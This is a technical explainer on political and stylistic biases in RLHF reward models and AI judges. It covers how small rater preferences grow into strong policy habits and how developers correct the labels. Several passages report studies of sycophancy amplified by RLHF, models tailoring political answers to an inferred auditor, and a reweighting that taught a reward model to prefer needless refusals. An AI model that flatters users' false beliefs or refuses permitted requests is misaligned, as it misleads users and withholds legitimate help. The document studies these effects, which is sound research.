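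Elle's study reached different conclusions about reward models' politics. She had seven of them, including UltraRM, score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, then converted the scores to probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models came closest to people from the South with less formal education. They matched people with more extreme political views less closely than they matched many other groups.

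This doesn't refute the finding of a left lean, because Elle measured something else. A reward model that gives every option a similar score will assign them nearly equal probabilities, so its answers will look most like those of whichever group is most divided. It could still score left-leaning statements slightly higher in most pairs. Elle also found that telling reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a political party, had little effect.

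The reward models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. TwinViews is public, so researchers could easily run the same test on newer ones.

### Why reward models might lean left

Raters' politics could explain some of the left lean in ordinary reward models, but not in those trained on truthfulness, whose labels came from collections of facts. Differences by topic also suggest that the two kinds of model lean left for partly different reasons. On animal rights, ordinary reward models strongly favoured the left-leaning side, while those trained on truthfulness showed almost no lean. The preference data may have added to the ordinary models' lean on this topic, but the two kinds were also built from different starting models, which could explain some of the difference.

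Leftover political content is a weak explanation. Fulay and colleagues searched for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. They then had a language model classify 1,000 examples from each dataset, which confirmed that political content was rare. A few slanted examples might still matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that about 100 planted pairs could create a preference for lists. But most of the political items in these datasets were factual and had no obvious slant, and Fulay and colleagues removed them before training. Their search could still have missed facts that people associate with one side without thinking of them as political.

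Differences in wording are harder to dismiss. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the two statements in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix mentions neither. Several of their printed right-leaning examples oppose a policy, such as a universal basic income or clean energy subsidies, while the left-leaning ones mostly propose one. Reward models that score a positive tone higher would then favour the left-leaning side whatever the policy.

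To test for such effects, the researchers trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases on each truthfulness dataset, then had it score TwinViews. If falsehoods and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", the classifier should also favor left-leaning statements. Its scores followed a pattern like the reward models' only when it was trained on the generated facts. They conclude that style does not explain most of the bias.

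This test can miss subtler similarities. FEVER's false statements often deny or restrict something, with phrases such as "incapable of" and "only ever". A language model could learn to penalise denial in general and apply the penalty to statements that oppose a policy, even when they share no phrases with the training data. The classifier was also trained only on the truthfulness datasets, so the test does not show whether wording explains the lean in ordinary reward models.

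Pretraining must play some part in the models trained on truthfulness. Facts about sprinters and leaf structure contain no information about labour unions, so any political lean on unions must depend on associations that Pythia learned earlier. For example, Pythia's pretraining data may include many accurate texts by people who also expressed left-leaning views. Larger models may learn more such associations, which would fit the finding that the lean grows with model size. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models trained on identical preference data can still differ in their values because they started from different language models, though it did not measure left-right political lean.

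But pretraining does not necessarily produce a left lean by itself. Fulay and colleagues cite Santurkar and others, who found that language models tended to lean further right before fine-tuning than after it. Fine-tuning may determine which associations from pretraining affect a model's scores.

The last possible explanation for the lean is that left-leaning positions are more often accurate, which could be true of some factual claims, such as those about the causes of global warming. However, models trained on truthfulness leaned furthest left on labour unions, and their lean on climate did not differ significantly from the regression's baseline. If accuracy explained the lean, it should be strongest on climate, where one side's statements are more likely to contradict established science. Most TwinViews statements are also about what the government or society should do, which a dataset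 of facts cannot settle.

A weaker version of this explanation is still possible. People who get facts right might also be more likely to hold certain political views, and a model could learn that association from their writing. Its preference for their views on paid leave would then reflect a real correlation, but it would not be evidence that their policy was better.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that any successfully aligned model will lean left. The differences by topic are evidence against a strong version of this view, as is the finding that Americans rated Google's models as close to neutral on average. An aligned model may well favour some left-leaning positions, such as equal treatment of gay people, without leaning left in general.

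The existing experiments do not settle which explanations are right. The table lists tests that could help.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' politics | Have left-leaning and right-leaning raters label the same pairs, and train a reward model on each set of labels | Each model leans the way its raters do |
| Leftover political content | Train only on facts far from politics, such as arithmetic | The lean disappears |
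| Wording | Rewrite both sides' positions so that each side proposes and opposes equally often | The lean shrinks or disappears |
| Pretraining | Train different language models on the same facts | The lean varies with the starting model |
| Accuracy | Test true and false claims that favour each side, separately from statements of values | The model prefers true claims from either side and has no lean on values |

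More than one explanation could be correct. A useful control would be to train models on the same truthfulness data with the labels randomly shuffled. If these models leaned left as often as the original models, learning to recognise truth could not be the cause of the lean.

### AI judges of political balance

Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of their chatbots' political bias in late 2025. Both used AI judges, which may share the bias they are supposed to detect.

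Anthropic's judge compares a chatbot's responses to paired requests from opposite political sides. A chatbot that wrote a persuasive essay for one side and a half-hearted one for the other would score badly. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article on the evaluation, gives these scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
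| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's own models did not come first, which is some evidence against simple favouritism, but the choice of judge still matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with a GPT model as judges of the same pairs of responses. Claude marked some pairs as uneven because one response had more depth or better evidence, even though both were helpful. Anthropic suggests that the two judges weigh parts of the same instructions differently.

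OpenAI's evaluation covers five kinds of political bias. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that accuses ChatGPT of left-wing bias, OpenAI reported that its newest model had 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of bias. The 0.01% figure depends heavily on what the judge counts as a sign of bias and on how many conversations are about politics.

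Hall criticises both companies for grading with their own models. In Hall's study with Westwood and Grimmer, language models were poor at predicting whether people would find an answer slanted. Hall also doubts that the public would trust a company's assessment of itself, even an accurate one.

Public ratings and Anthropic's test can disagree because they measure different things. In late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok as the most left-slanted of the major models, but Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. These results could both be right, since a chatbot can help both sides equally well when they ask for help and still lean left when it answers a neutral question. A developer who used either measure as a training reward would therefore improve only one kind of balance.

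AI judges also make mistakes when they classify political text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that treated its own left-leaning views as neutral should label neutral articles as right-leaning, so a judge's politics do not reliably predict the direction of its errors. The low detection rate for far-right text is a more direct problem, because a judge that hardly ever recognises such text cannot grade it fairly.

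A model judge may detect bias but not take it into account when choosing between texts. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) asked models which of several articles was least biased and which they preferred. Command R+ generally preferred the articles it had judged least biased, but Qwen and Mistral did so less consistently. A developer who wants neutral answers should therefore ask the judge about bias directly, as well as which answer is better.

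The wording of a test can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default on three political tests but moved right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. Across the models, this shift was eight times as large as the shift in the other direction. The paper interprets the default lean as partly a guess about who is asking. But models that already lean left have less room to move that way, which could account for some of the difference.

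Limits on length can also make a chatbot look more partisan. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 *Washington Post* investigation in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* later reran the test and got similar results for ChatGPT with the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit. Without the limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions, to 34%. A reward that penalises length could have a similar effect, because an answer needs space to explain both sides.

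## How a weak link in the labels becomes a strong habit in the model

Many of the preferences researchers found in ordinary preference data are slight. In the Skywork sample, for instance, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. A language model can still develop a strong habit from such labels, because training a policy against a reward multiplies small differences in score. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate raters' preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models do.

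### From a 55% win rate to a 93% habit

Suppose that raters choose a reply with a stylistic marker, such as a closing offer of further help, over an equally good reply without it 55% of the time. Suppose also that the language model uses the marker in 20% of its replies before RLHF. A reward model that fits these labels exactly adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, to the score of a reply with the marker.

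*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that in the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the log-odds of one reply against another rise by the difference in their scores divided by β. Two replies that differ only in the marker have scores 0.20 apart, so training multiplies the odds of the one with the marker by e^(0.20/β). If the rest of the score also follows the same distribution in replies with and without the marker, the same factor applies to the marker's overall use:

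new odds of the marker = old odds × e^(0.20/β).

A starting rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. With β at 0.1, the factor is 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.85 and the rate to 65%. The table gives the results for other values of β and for a marker that starts out rare.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Rate after training, from 20% | Rate after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% | 1.2% |
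| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | 36% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The setting in the last row is realistic, since Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 to train a small Llama model. But the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The factor e^(0.20/β) equals (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), so training raises the raters' odds to the power of 1/β. With β at 1 and a starting rate of 50%, the policy would use the marker in 55% of its replies, which matches the marker's win rate among raters. Values of β below 1 exaggerate the preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify a majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, warns that small errors in combining different raters' preferences can grow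 in the same way.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that if 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, a policy that only maximises reward, with no penalty, will always give the majority's answer. They would prefer a policy that reproduces the 51–49 split. On a question of taste, a developer could defend always giving the majority's answer because it pleases more users each time. But when a spurious cue causes the split, neither policy reflects the quality of the answers.

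Best-of-N selection also makes the marker more common, and how much depends on how widely the replies' scores vary for other reasons. Suppose 20% of replies have the marker. If scores varied only with the marker, the best of 16 replies would have it whenever any of the 16 did, which is 97% of the time. If the rest of the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the rate rises only from 20% to about 26%.

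### Where the calculation breaks down

Replies with a marker usually differ from other replies in more than the marker. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that allows for this. They apply it to replies that agree with a user's false belief, but it holds for any habit that a reply either has or lacks:

change in the habit's rate = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

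Here *p* is the starting rate, and *m*₁, *m*₀ and *Z* are the averages of e^(reward/β) among replies with the habit, replies without it, and all replies. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never has the habit, so the rate usually changes little in those cases.

Because of the exponential, a few replies with very high scores can determine the result. Suppose β is 0.1 and every reply without the habit scores 0. Among replies with the habit, 90% score −0.5 and 10% score +0.5, so their average is −0.4. The habit still spreads from 20% to 79% of replies, because training favours the few that score +0.5. When optimisation is strong, comparing average scores can therefore wrongly predict whether a habit will spread.

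The worked case also assumes that the marker wins 55% of the time in every kind of pair. If its win rate varies, its average reward bonus depends on its average log-odds of winning. For example, the marker might win 55% of the time on nine prompts out of ten but only 10% of the time on the tenth, perhaps because that prompt asks for a condolence letter, where the marker is out of place. Its overall win rate would be 50.5%, but its average bonus would be −0.04.

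Real training also stops before the policy reaches its target. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because the policy has still moved towards a biased target. A policy also learns only from the replies it writes during training, so it may seldom be rewarded for a marker that is very rare in them.

Finally, many habits are a matter of degree. Replies can grow much longer than any the raters saw, and the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. The formula still applies, but we can no longer predict those scores from the raters' labels.

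### Two routes from labels to a learned cue

So far the bonus has come from raters who like the marker. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe this route and another that needs no biased rater. They analyse DPO in a simplified setting, where a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features and differences in score are small. With one feature for quality and one spurious cue, their solution gives

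weight on the cue ∝ *V* × (winners' lead in the cue) − *C* × (winners' lead in quality).

A lead is the average difference between winning and losing replies. *V* is the average squared difference in quality within a pair, and *C* is the average product of the quality difference and the cue difference. Higher values mean better quality and more of the cue, so *C* is positive when the better reply in a pair tends to have more of the cue.

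Moya and colleagues call one route mean spurious bias. If the preferred replies contain more of the cue on average, the cue gets a positive weight even when it has no connection with quality (*C* = 0). Raters who like the cue will produce this difference. Moya and colleagues formally assume that raters ignore the cue, which rules out this cause, but they also give raters' liking for longer or more formal replies as an example of how spurious features arise.

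The other route is correlation leakage, in which the cue correlates with real quality and the reward model gives it some of the weight that quality should have. Suppose half of all answers are accurate, and 60% of accurate answers contain a list, compared with 40% of inaccurate ones. Raters don't care about lists. They choose the accurate answer 80% of the time when only one is accurate, and otherwise choose at random. Answers with lists will then beat answers without them 56% of the time. A reward model that could not detect accuracy would learn a bonus of 0.24 points for lists, which is larger than the bonus it learned when raters liked the marker.

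With β at 0.1, this bonus would raise the share of answers with lists from 50% to 92%, but it would raise the share of accurate answers only from 50% to 58%. Even that small gain depends on lists remaining a sign of accuracy. If the policy learns to add lists to inaccurate answers, the reward will rise without any gain in accuracy.

However, a cue that correlates with quality gets no weight if raters judge only quality, in line with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model can measure quality exactly. The two terms in Moya and colleagues' solution then cancel, because winners have more of the cue only to the extent that their higher quality predicts. This exception is consistent with the theorem, under which the weight is "generically" nonzero. Leakage is still likely in practice, because reward models often cannot determine whether an answer is accurate. Training that stops early could also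 leave some weight on the cue, since the first step of training adds weight to anything that winners have more of.

An experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) supports the second route. The share of replies containing a marker weakly tied to quality rose from 11.0% to 33.2% under best-of-16 selection, although the AI judge that labelled the pairs did not favour the marker itself. The share did not rise when replies with and without the marker were about equally good.

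Collecting more preference pairs from the same source doesn't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues show that extra data makes the estimated weights more precise but leaves the same reliance on the cue. That reliance does harm when the cue's relation to quality changes between training and use. In one test, they trained a language model on choices between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and the building's age only correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to its training data, 74% when they weakened the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it. They propose training on ties, which are pairs of equal quality that differ in the cue.

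### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts as a language model, so some of its preferences may predate its training on labels. To look for such preferences, Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower (*d* = 0.40 to 0.43).

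Those ten reward models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own to isolate the influence of the base model. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same until the end.

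They also used a second dataset to vary the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More pairs reduced the gap, but largely overcoming it took about 100,000 or more. Even after 100,000 pairs, a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and those built on the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

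The same differences appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma base models, including versions without instruction tuning, which suggests that they come from pretraining. However, Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and fuller training might remove more of the gap. They also measured values in single words, not style in full replies. The nearest evidence on style comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found a slight preference for bold text in a reward model whose preference data contained no bold text.

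Reward models can score replies differently even when their base models come from the same developer. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. They trained five reward models from each version on the same preference data. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different replies more than half the time. The preference data had left many scores undetermined, and pretraining influenced how each reward model set them.

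The base model also sets the starting rate of each habit in policy training. Xiao and colleagues stress that the KL penalty passes on the starting model's bias even if the reward model represents raters perfectly. In the worked case with β at 0.1, a model that begins by using the marker in 20% of replies ends at 65%, while one that begins at 50% ends at 88%. If a developer builds both the reward model and the policy from the same language model, that model's leanings can affect the result twice.

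### Growth measured in trained models

Eisenstein and colleagues were among the first to trace habits from preference data into trained policies. In data for training a helpful chatbot, lists appeared in about 8% of preferred replies and about 8% of rejected ones. With three of their five reward models, RLHF produced policies that used lists in roughly half their replies. A policy trained on the five scores combined also used lists in about half its replies, because the reward models shared a bias toward lists.

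Raters may have slightly preferred lists even though lists appeared in 8% of both preferred and rejected replies. Raising a rate from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5. If β were 0.05, a reward bonus of 0.12 points would be enough to do this, which corresponds to a win rate of only 53%. With that win rate, lists would appear in about 8.4% of preferred replies and 7.6% of rejected ones, both of which round to 8%. Some of the preference for lists may also have come from the base models.

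The same researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries and those that copied slightly more from the post. After training with the combined reward, the length of the summaries had doubled, as had the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post, allowing gaps. A longer summary has more room for copied text, so the extra length may partly explain the extra copying.

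In a more recent case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than replies to the same task that didn't. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

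The habit also spread to replies that the reward had never covered. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The worked case rules out this transfer because it treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which it reused some model-written replies as examples for later training, making the next model more likely to mention goblins.

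The company does not report the size of the bonus or the strength of its KL penalty, so we cannot check the rise against the formula. The 76.2% figure measures how consistently the reward favoured the words, not by how much. The Nerdy prompt also included a request for playful language, which explains some of the mentions. Even so, the case shows how rewarding a broad style can unintentionally promote one of its incidental features.

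### Links that do not grow

Optimisation can also weaken a habit. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these questions and less common on those where corrections scored higher. A developer who knew only that raters sometimes reward agreement could not have predicted both results.

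A preference in a reward model may also fail to reach the policy, as Ryan and colleagues found with the Starling reward model's bias towards the United States. Their questions about countries may have had little in common with the training prompts, which would have given the policy few chances to be rewarded for that bias.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with ordinary RLHF for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model, and its expressed confidence stayed at the starting level. Other researchers have found that reward models tend to penalise hedges, and at the study's β of 0.02, even a bonus of 0.20 points for confident wording would have multiplied its odds by about 22,000 in the ideal policy. The reward model may have given confidence no overall advantage on these prompts, or 600 steps may have left the policy far from the ideal. The starting model may also have expressed high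 confidence in nearly every answer already, which would have left little room for an increase.

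## Correcting the labels and the training data

Policy training can turn a small reward bonus into a strong tendency, so developers have good reason to remove the bonus from the labels and training data. They can change how raters work, add new pairs, give existing pairs more or less weight, or override some labels.

### Instructions, separate scores and different raters

The simplest correction is to tell raters more about the task. Annotators were less likely to label AAL tweets offensive when Maarten Sap's team told them the tweets' likely dialect. But instructions don't always work. Students in Taber and Lodge's study still favoured their own side's arguments after repeated reminders to be fair.

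Developers can also ask for a separate score for each quality instead of one overall verdict, so that length or fluency cannot make up for mistakes. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this on answers to 40 everyday questions. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer that differed in length, factual errors and language mistakes. One false answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

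When 377 crowdworkers gave overall verdicts, they rated 100-word answers with several major errors above correct 50-word answers. The gap in ratings implies that the longer, false answer would win about 58% of comparisons between the two. Wu and Aji then asked for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's judgments improved significantly, especially on accuracy. The crowdworkers' judgments did not, and a separate accuracy score is little use if the rater hasn't checked the facts.

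The choice of raters seemed to matter more. Twenty experts given the same instructions as the crowdworkers rated the short correct answers well above the long false ones. They also favoured long answers less than the crowdworkers or the AI judges did. But their ratings are rough because they made only 200 comparisons. Expertise also may not help with every cue, since experts in the MultiPref data favoured formal language almost as much as non-experts did.

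A broader pool of raters would cancel out opposing biases, such as those of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, but not a bias that most groups share. For example, speakers of low-prestige dialects often give their own dialect low status ratings. Wu and Aji's results also cover only ratings, so they do not show how much a reward model would improve if it were trained on better ones.

If expert time is scarce, developers can direct it to the most doubtful labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how a reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. To test this on length bias, they flipped 6.56% of the labels in a sample of Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour longer answers. With a trusted set in which the better answers were concise, their method found the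 flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several other detectors did.

In the original data, human annotators checked 100 pairs that the method had flagged and judged 47 of them mislabelled. Flipping all 100 labels would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it fixed, so the method is better suited to choosing labels for people to recheck. Min and colleagues also used influence scores to bring a non-expert's judgments closer to an expert's, but they simulated both raters.

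### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues keep the existing labels and add new pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They take pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer has an unwanted feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then adds the feature to the rejected answer, and the original chosen answer stays the preferred one. They mix these pairs with ordinary Arena comparisons and use them to train existing reward models further.

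Averaged over five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

Each feature had 100 test pairs, so a change of 3 to 5 points means a model's agreement changed on only about three to five pairs, and the three smaller changes could partly be noise. The two large improvements are more convincing, although Bharadwaj and colleagues made the human judgments on vagueness themselves.

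Before the correction, the models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so there was no excess to remove. The loss explains why training pushed them down anyway. Let *q* be the chosen answer's lead in score from everything except the feature, and *b* the bonus that the model gives the feature. Only the rejected answer in an added pair has the feature, so the loss is

−log σ(*q* − *b*).

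This loss keeps falling as *b* falls, even after *b* has changed from a bonus to a penalty. Only the other training data limit how far *b* falls. A developer should therefore check that the model overvalues a feature before using this loss, and check for overcorrection afterwards.

The rewriting can also make a label false, because lengthening the rejected answer may make it better than the chosen one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) guards against this with an AI judge, which sees the two answers in random order. It keeps a pair only if the judge finds that the chosen answer is still better in substance and that only the rejected one has the unwanted feature. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward models. However, a judge with the same bias would tend to discard the pairs in which the feature is most persuasive, and those may be the most useful for training.

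Only the rejected answer has passed through GPT-4o, so a reward model could also learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test could miss this, because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in each test pair.

### Why a tie removes a bonus

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the cue, with the winner chosen at random. Ties are treated as ordinary preference pairs, so the loss function doesn't change.

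Let *m* be the difference between the two scores. Since each response is equally likely to be the winner, the average loss on a tie is

−½[log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)].

With equal scores, the loss is 0.693. If the reward model gives the cue a bonus of 1 point, the loss is 0.313 when the label happens to favour the cue and 1.313 when it doesn't, which averages 0.813. The bonus raises the loss in the second case more than it lowers it in the first, so the average loss is lowest with no bonus. The slope of the average loss is ½ tanh(*m*/2), which has the same sign as the score difference *m*, so training moves *m* towards zero from either side. Counterfactual pairs, by contrast, can push a bonus past zero. Ties don't directly affect the model's weight for quality, because the two responses don't differ in quality.

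Suppose again that a formal answer wins 55 of 100 pairs that differ only in formality, so the reward model learns a bonus of 0.20 points. If a developer adds 100 ties that also differ in formality, the formal answer wins about 105 of the 200 pairs, and the bonus falls to 0.10. With 300 ties it falls to 0.05. The bonus never reaches zero, because the formal answer still wins more than half of the original pairs.

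Ties that differ more strongly in the cue have a larger effect. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the fraction of the cue's weight that remains is at most

*av* / (*av* + (1 − *a*)*t*).

Here *a* is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, *v* is the average squared difference in the cue within ordinary pairs, and *t* is the same average within ties. If *t* is five times *v* and ties make up 30% of the data, at most 32% of the weight remains.

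### Tests of tie training

The main test on a language model used the invented hotels, where lobby size and other irrelevant features correlated with quality during training. Moya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B using DPO, with and without ties. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
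|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so extra data alone cannot explain why the stronger contrast worked better. Some reliance on the irrelevant features probably remains, because a model that ignored them should do equally well on all three tests if the tests are equally hard.

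Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a third possible outcome avoided this decline. The experiments did not use ties built to isolate a cue, so they do not show that Moya and colleagues' method would have the same effect.

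Responses that really are equally good are hard to find in practice. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the same team, suggests using pairs that raters call equally good, which some companies seem to collect and then discard. Another suggestion is to have a language model change many features of a response without changing its quality, then have raters check the result. Training on ties can also weaken a model's reliance on cues that nobody has thought of, as long as the tied responses differ in them.

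But if the raters are biased, their ties can preserve that bias. Suppose they overrate formality by 0.20 points. When they call a formal and an informal answer equally good, the formal one is actually 0.20 points worse. To score the two equally, a reward model must add 0.20 points for formality, as the raters do. Ties can stop the model from crediting a cue for quality that the raters recognise, but they cannot correct the raters' preference for the cue. The blog post acknowledges that the method can do no better than the judgment used to find the ties. Pairs that differ only in the cue avoid this problem, but they require a reliable rewriter.

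### Choosing which ties to use

A tie whose two responses already get equal scores has no effect on training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs, then pick the ties whose responses it scores furthest apart. They also tried estimating how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the cue, which takes more compute.

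On the hotel task, accuracy with the correlation reversed was 92.1% using 500 ties chosen by score gap and 74.6% using 500 random ties. In another task, the preferred answer was always the safe one, and the researchers inserted emojis that usually went with safe answers in training but with unsafe ones in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The less resource-intensive selection method did about as well as the more intensive one on hotels and better on emojis. Its advantage over random choice shrank as it selected more of the available ties.

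In these experiments, the researchers built the ties themselves and knew that the responses in each were close to equal. With natural data, choosing ties by score gap could backfire. If the responses in some supposed ties really differ in quality, a good reward model will score them far apart, so the method will tend to select those mislabeled pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties and how many to use.

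### Reweighting existing pairs

Developers can also keep their preference data and give some pairs more weight than others. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which presents each answer in three versions, one short, one detailed in plain text and one detailed with formatting. The more elaborate style belongs to the better answer in the easy comparisons and to the worse answer in the hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

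They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then calculated weights that should make the model better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, and retrained it. The weight of a pair is

1 + α × (how well its estimated effects match the target),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Some weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench and on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

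| Measure | Before | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Requests that a model should answer, easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The three-target correction raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 14.2 points, but the gain was 36 points for chat and close to zero for code. The correction also made the model worse at rating a full answer above a needless refusal.

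Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. The length correction had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed 27% of their labels, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers reset the weights to 1, accuracy on the easy requests fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on hard comparisons remained. A correction that set separate targets for five kinds of request also avoided most of the damage, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

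These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. RewardBench 2 isn't fully independent either, since they consulted it when choosing their settings. The method also takes a lot of compute. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires retraining. The same weights worked on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on hard comparisons, but the gain on a Llama model was only 2.8 points.

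### Overruling raters and giving them separate weights

In their audit, Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters often preferred unsafe answers to refusals. They flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other kinds of question did not change significantly.

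Relabelling is easy once an audit has found the pattern. But the developer is overruling voters for the sake of safety, not correcting a mistake, since the voters may have wanted exactly the answers they chose. Flipping the labels also changes evaluation results. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ranking with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

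If raters disagree on a matter of taste, a developer can weight a feature separately for each rater. Movva and colleagues did this for the use of paragraphs or lists, the feature on which annotators in the Community Alignment dataset differed most. They started from the average preference and adjusted it using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations. This improved the AUC for predicting annotators' choices by at most 1.1%. The benefit is small, but the method lets a developer personalise formatting without also personalising politics. Personalising politics could give users only views they already hold.

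### Applying these methods to dialect

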